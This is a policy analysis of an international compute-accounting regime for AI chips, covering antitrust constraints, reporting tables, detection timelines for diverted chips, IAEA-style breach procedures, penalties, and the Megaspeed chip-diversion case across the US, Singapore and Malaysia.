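Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US law may treat a joint slowdown as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, and that existing legal protections cover only part of the risk. Public statements of support are fairly thin evidence of such an agreement, but a signed deal among the same companies to limit their chip purchases would be much stronger. Companies are safer obeying a limit set by law, which is a strong reason for governments to set the ceilings.

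Sharing the data creates a separate antitrust problem. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this statement covered warnings and defences, not sensitive information on prices, output, customers or plans. A list of a rival's chips and delivery dates is much closer to information on output and plans.

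Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some safety conversations, while OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said there was no need to wait for one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Guidance may come soon, because the antitrust agencies are rewriting their rules on collaboration between competitors for the first time since 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

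Healthcare guidance that US antitrust agencies withdrew in 2023 gives an idea of how competitors can share data safely. An independent party had to collect the data, the figures had to be more than three months old, and each published statistic had to combine data from at least five firms, with no firm accounting for more than 25% of it. A combined total for the five largest American owners of AI compute would have failed this test, because Google has about 35% of that total. Reports should therefore go to a government or an independent body, and competitors should see only what the public sees.

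### A first version for willing states

A modest version could begin with countries that make chips, such as the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and countries that host or trade them, such as Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. It would need a memorandum between governments, national reporting laws and a small secretariat. It would not cap compute or have inspectors of its own.

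| Who reports | What they report | How often | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and manufacturers | Chips sold, by model and first buyer | Every three months | Their own government and the secretariat |
| Exporting governments | Shipments to other members, with importers' names | Every month | The importing government and the secretariat |
| Host governments | Chips at sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents, with owners and main users | Every six months | The secretariat, and the governments of those owners and users if they are members |
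| The secretariat | National totals | Every six months | The public |
| The secretariat | Shipments that don't match | As it finds them | The governments concerned |

With 50 staff at $200,000 each, the secretariat would cost $10 million a year, the price of about 250 AI chips. No member should be able to stop it from publishing a total. The United States would have to report its domestic data centres as well as its exports. Otherwise the accounts would omit the largest stock of compute, and other governments would have less reason to join. Pax Silica's planned working group on supply chains could host the talks, as long as it invited Malaysia and Taiwan.

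Because sales are growing so fast, accounts that covered only new chips would soon include most of the members' stock. If that stock doubled every year and few chips were retired, half of it would be on record after one year and three-quarters after two. But the MIRI draft argues that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which doesn't shrink as the recorded stock grows.

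This version would miss military chips that governments chose not to report, sites that owners kept just below the cut-off, and users who rented through several intermediaries. It would also depend on honest reports, since nobody from outside would visit the sites. The largest omission would be China's chips, including those it made itself, imported legally before the start date, or had already obtained through smugglers. For chips sold after the start date, though, members could use the shipments they couldn't match to set a rough upper limit on how many chips had gone missing on the way to their buyers, and therefore on how many could have reached China that way.

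## Responding to a breach or an unexplained gap

When an inspector counts fewer chips than the records show, somebody has to decide how serious the gap is, who caused it and what to do. Proposals for tracking AI chips cover these decisions in much less detail than detection. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, list the response to a violation among the questions their taxonomy leaves open. How quickly anyone has to act depends on what the missing chips could be used for.

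### How much warning a gap leaves

The time a group of chips needs to finish a training run is

time = operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation)

where speed is each chip's rated operations per second and utilisation is the share of that speed it delivers in practice. At 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. A run of 10^27 operations would take them 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days.

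| Size of run | With 10,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 3 days | 7 hours | 79 |
| 10^25 operations | 29 days | 3 days | 790 |
| 10^26 operations | 290 days | 29 days | 7,900 |
| 10^27 operations | 8 years | 290 days | 79,000 |

The middle columns help to decide how often the accounts must close. Suppose they close every 90 days and somebody diverts 100,000 chips the day after a close. If matching records, asking questions and inspecting sites take another 60 days, 150 days will have passed, leaving 140 to stop a run of 10^27 operations. But if the limit is 10^25 and 10,000 chips are missing, the run could be over before even monthly accounts closed. With a limit of 10^24, only continuous checks, such as daily signed replies from the chips, would be fast enough.

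The last column shows the smallest gap the accounts must detect. This threshold resembles the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). In the earlier example, clerical errors made a count of 1.2 million chips uncertain by about 12,000. Accounts that accurate would reveal a gap of 79,000 chips but could easily miss one of 7,900. A limit on training runs of 10^26 operations or less would therefore need more accurate records.

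These times could be too long. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which makes each chip 2.5 times as fast and cuts 290 days to 116. The times could also be too short, because smuggled chips need a building, power and cooling before they can run, and setting these up may take months unless someone has already prepared the site.

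The missing chips may also be spread across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could combine many 5,000-chip clusters, each drawing about 6 megawatts. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips, and each cluster would be small enough for satellites to miss. If slow connections halved the chips' utilisation, a run of 10^27 operations would take about 580 days. A coordinating body should therefore add up small gaps from different countries as well as judging each one alone.

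Excess compute at a declared site is easier to deal with, because inspectors know where it is and can ask the owner to switch it off. But if the owner refuses, the calculation has to include its whole stock, not just the excess.

### From a query to a finding

Nuclear inspectors distinguish "discrepancies", which a state can readily explain, from "anomalies", which could indicate diversion. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) finds that "diversion" and "non-compliance" still have no accepted definitions, although the agency has reported six states for non-compliance. A compute agreement should define its terms in advance. The steps below combine nuclear practice with the deadlines in the MIRI draft.

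| Step | What should justify it | Deadline in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Query | A mismatch larger than normal error | Acknowledgement within 36 hours |
| Explanation | Evidence from the holder that others can check | 5 days |
| Special inspection | Credible information about a suspicious site | Access within 24 hours of the council's decision |
| Finding | A breach is more likely than not, or inspectors can't verify that there was none | None |
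| Penalty | A finding, with a penalty in proportion to it | None |

The second ground for a finding matters because a state can hide the evidence. According to Carlson, the negotiators of the standard nuclear agreement expected that inspectors would rarely be able to prove diversion, so they let the IAEA's board act when the agency couldn't rule it out. The IAEA (1993) told the UN Security Council that the board had used both grounds against North Korea in April 1993. The board found the country in non-compliance and declared that the agency couldn't verify that no material had gone to weapons. The state must still have a fair chance to explain. For example, a safety problem may justify keeping inspectors out for a while if the state helps them find another way to check.

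This process can take years. The IAEA began investigating Iran's secret nuclear activities in 2002 and referred the case to the Security Council in February 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). In that time, 100,000 H100s could have finished at least three runs of 10^27 operations.

The United States uses a lower standard for its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The Bureau of Industry and Security needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company poses a significant risk. A committee drawn from several departments adds names by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove or modify an entry. A low standard suits a temporary halt in deliveries, because waiting for proof could take longer than the training run. But mistakes are hard to correct if one department can block removal. A joint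 system could let such a halt expire after, say, 60 days unless there had been a finding.

### Error, smuggling, tolerance and withdrawal

If a gap is due to a clerical error, inspectors should be able to find most of the missing chips, and the records should contain some unexplained surpluses as well as shortages. The remedy is better record-keeping. The IAEA's board was fairly lenient with South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005–08, which had failed to declare some of their nuclear material or activities. It considered the breaches very serious but did not find either country non-compliant. Carlson points to poor training and weak regulators in both countries.

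If a company has diverted the chips, most of the missing ones were probably delivered to a few buyers. The penalty has to reach the people behind the company, because they can start another one. After the United States blacklisted the Chinese server maker Sugon in 2019, its leaders formed Nettrix, which took over Sugon's technology and customers, according to TechRepublic's *China's AI Ambitions Curbed as US Cracks Down on Military-Linked Tech Firms*. The United States later blacklisted Nettrix too. A registry of beneficial owners would make such successor companies easier to spot.

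Proving that a government has tolerated smuggling is harder, since it need not have given any written order. Officials may fail to find the chips because they look away or because they lack staff. A fair test would be to offer the government help and a deadline. If it still refused access or ignored specific leads, the coordinating body could reasonably hold it responsible.

Open withdrawal needs no investigation, but it is the hardest breach to reverse. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. A country that leaves to use its chips has little reason to comply, and if it has a large stock of them, it could finish a frontier training run long before the notice expires.

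The draft mentions stronger barriers, such as "kill switches" that let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. It also suggests licences that several countries must renew, or putting important data centres in third countries. Each would have to be in place before a dispute began.

### What penalties can do

| Response | How soon it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
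| Fines and lost deposits | Months or years | Smuggling may still pay |
| Suspended chip deliveries | At once for new chips, years for the whole stock | Leaves existing chips running |
| Loss of cloud access | Hours or days | Affects only rented compute, and only where the provider cooperates |
| Trade measures, such as sanctions | Months or years | Also hurt the countries that impose them |
| Sabotage, seizure or military strikes | Hours to weeks | Could start a war |

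Fines have to be large to deter smuggling. Suppose a smuggler earns an extra $8,000 on a $40,000 chip and investigators catch one chip in four. The fine would need to be $32,000 for each chip caught just to cancel the expected profit. That is 16 times the 5% deposit in the registry proposal, which would be $2,000 on this chip.

Stopping deliveries works slowly against a country that already has many chips. Suppose a country has 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of a world total of 20 million, and every supplier stops selling to it. If it loses a fifth of its chips in the first year, as in the earlier example, it will still have 800,000, enough to finish a training run of 10^27 operations in 36 days. Its share of the world's compute falls much faster. If everyone else's stock of chips doubles each year, the country will have about 2% after one year and less than 1% after two. The threat of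 a cutoff may therefore influence a country that wants to compete over several years, but it won't stop one that wants to finish a single training run.

The threat is also weaker if the country makes its own chips. If it had a domestic supplier the size of Huawei, its stock would keep growing, because Huawei's estimated output in 2025 was more than twice what the country would lose in a year.

The MIRI draft goes furthest, with "protective actions" that include cyber attacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Members should try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first, except in an emergency. A member that acts must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Protective actions require "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about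 to, in violation of the agreement. That is a loose standard for an attack on another country, especially when the attacking member is the first to judge the evidence.

The draft cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. The strikes damaged the sites but also made it much harder to account for Iran's nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors into the affected sites since, and the IAEA can't verify what happened to the country's near-weapons-grade uranium (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). In September 2026 the agency's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. China and Russia, which both have vetoes there, opposed the resolution (IntelliNews, 2026). A strike on data centres could similarly leave inspectors unable to tell how many chips had survived or where they had gone.

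### Megaspeed and three governments

Megaspeed is the Singaporean cloud company that reportedly imported about 50,000 more GPUs than Nvidia catalogued at its sites. US officials began investigating it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list in June 2025. The US government added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on November 23, 2026.

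That was about 18 months after the request for records. Epoch AI counts the missing GPUs as equivalent to 111,000 H100s, which could have finished a run of 10^27 operations in about 260 days if all of them had been used for it. There is no public evidence that anyone used them this way, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

Lack of evidence may not have been the only reason for the delay. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had added no one to the list since October 2025 and had held off on adding the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, among others. Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a bill that would force a decision within 30 days, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

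The listing also came too late to affect most of Megaspeed's purchases. The company and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Suppliers now need a licence to send it new chips or spare parts and will probably not get one, but Megaspeed can keep using the chips it has. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that one of the listed companies belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies diverting chips and plans to contest the decision.

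Singapore had started its own investigation in February 2025. An anonymous tip led police to raid 22 locations that month, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud, according to CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports*. Singapore doesn't enforce American export controls, so its police investigated whether buyers had lied about where servers were going. To prove that, they needed records from the United States, where the servers came from, and from the countries that received them.

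*Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (The Straits Times, 2026) covers a statement that Singapore's home affairs ministry made on November 12, 2026, about the investigation of Megaspeed's former chief executive. Singapore first learned that the United States was interested in Megaspeed when American officials visited the company in June 2025. Singapore's police then repeatedly asked for help getting information from Super Micro, but received "limited information or assistance". In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence to show that the former chief executive had made false declarations. They returned her passport, and she left the country that day. The investigation of the company continues.

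The State Department had nothing to add when The Straits Times asked about cooperation for its article *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. Washington may have been protecting its own criminal investigation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on November 24 that the two governments were working out how to share information, according to the newspaper's *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

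Many of the servers went to Malaysia, whose trade minister said on November 10 that Megaspeed's local subsidiary was not under investigation because there was no "credible evidence or a formal request from any foreign authority". The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that three days later his ministry said it was checking whether chips had left the country. The United States could get the suppliers' records, Singapore could question the company, and Malaysia could inspect the buildings. A duty to answer one another's queries within days would have helped all three.

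The case also hurt companies that nobody had accused. Bankers told the newspaper that lenders had halted about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres. "The moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you," one said. It would therefore be fairer to keep the first query confidential and publish only unresolved cases.

### Would penalties keep countries out?

Penalties can discourage governments from joining an agreement at all, because members must submit declarations and accept inspections that could lead to sanctions. Countries with honest but disorganised officials have particular reason to worry, since they could be punished for mistakes in their declarations.

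The MIRI draft encourages countries to join by making it worse to stay out. Members get access to AI infrastructure, non-members may face sanctions, and protective actions apply to both groups. This might persuade a small country that imports all its chips, but a government that joins under threat may cooperate as little as it can.

Milder penalties for honest mistakes would probably attract more members. The agreement could give countries a year to correct their first declarations without punishment. After that, suppliers could hold back as many chips as were missing until the country found or explained them. For the country in the earlier example, which receives 400,000 chips a year and can't find 30,000, that would be less than a month's deliveries. An honest government could tolerate that, and a dishonest one would gain no chips overall, although it could still use the hidden ones.

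None of this settles what happens if the United States or China breaks the rules. The MIRI draft's council acts by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself. That veto would make each more willing to join, but the main penalty left for a violation would be that the other country stopped complying too. The United States responded this way in 2019, when it accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and withdrew.
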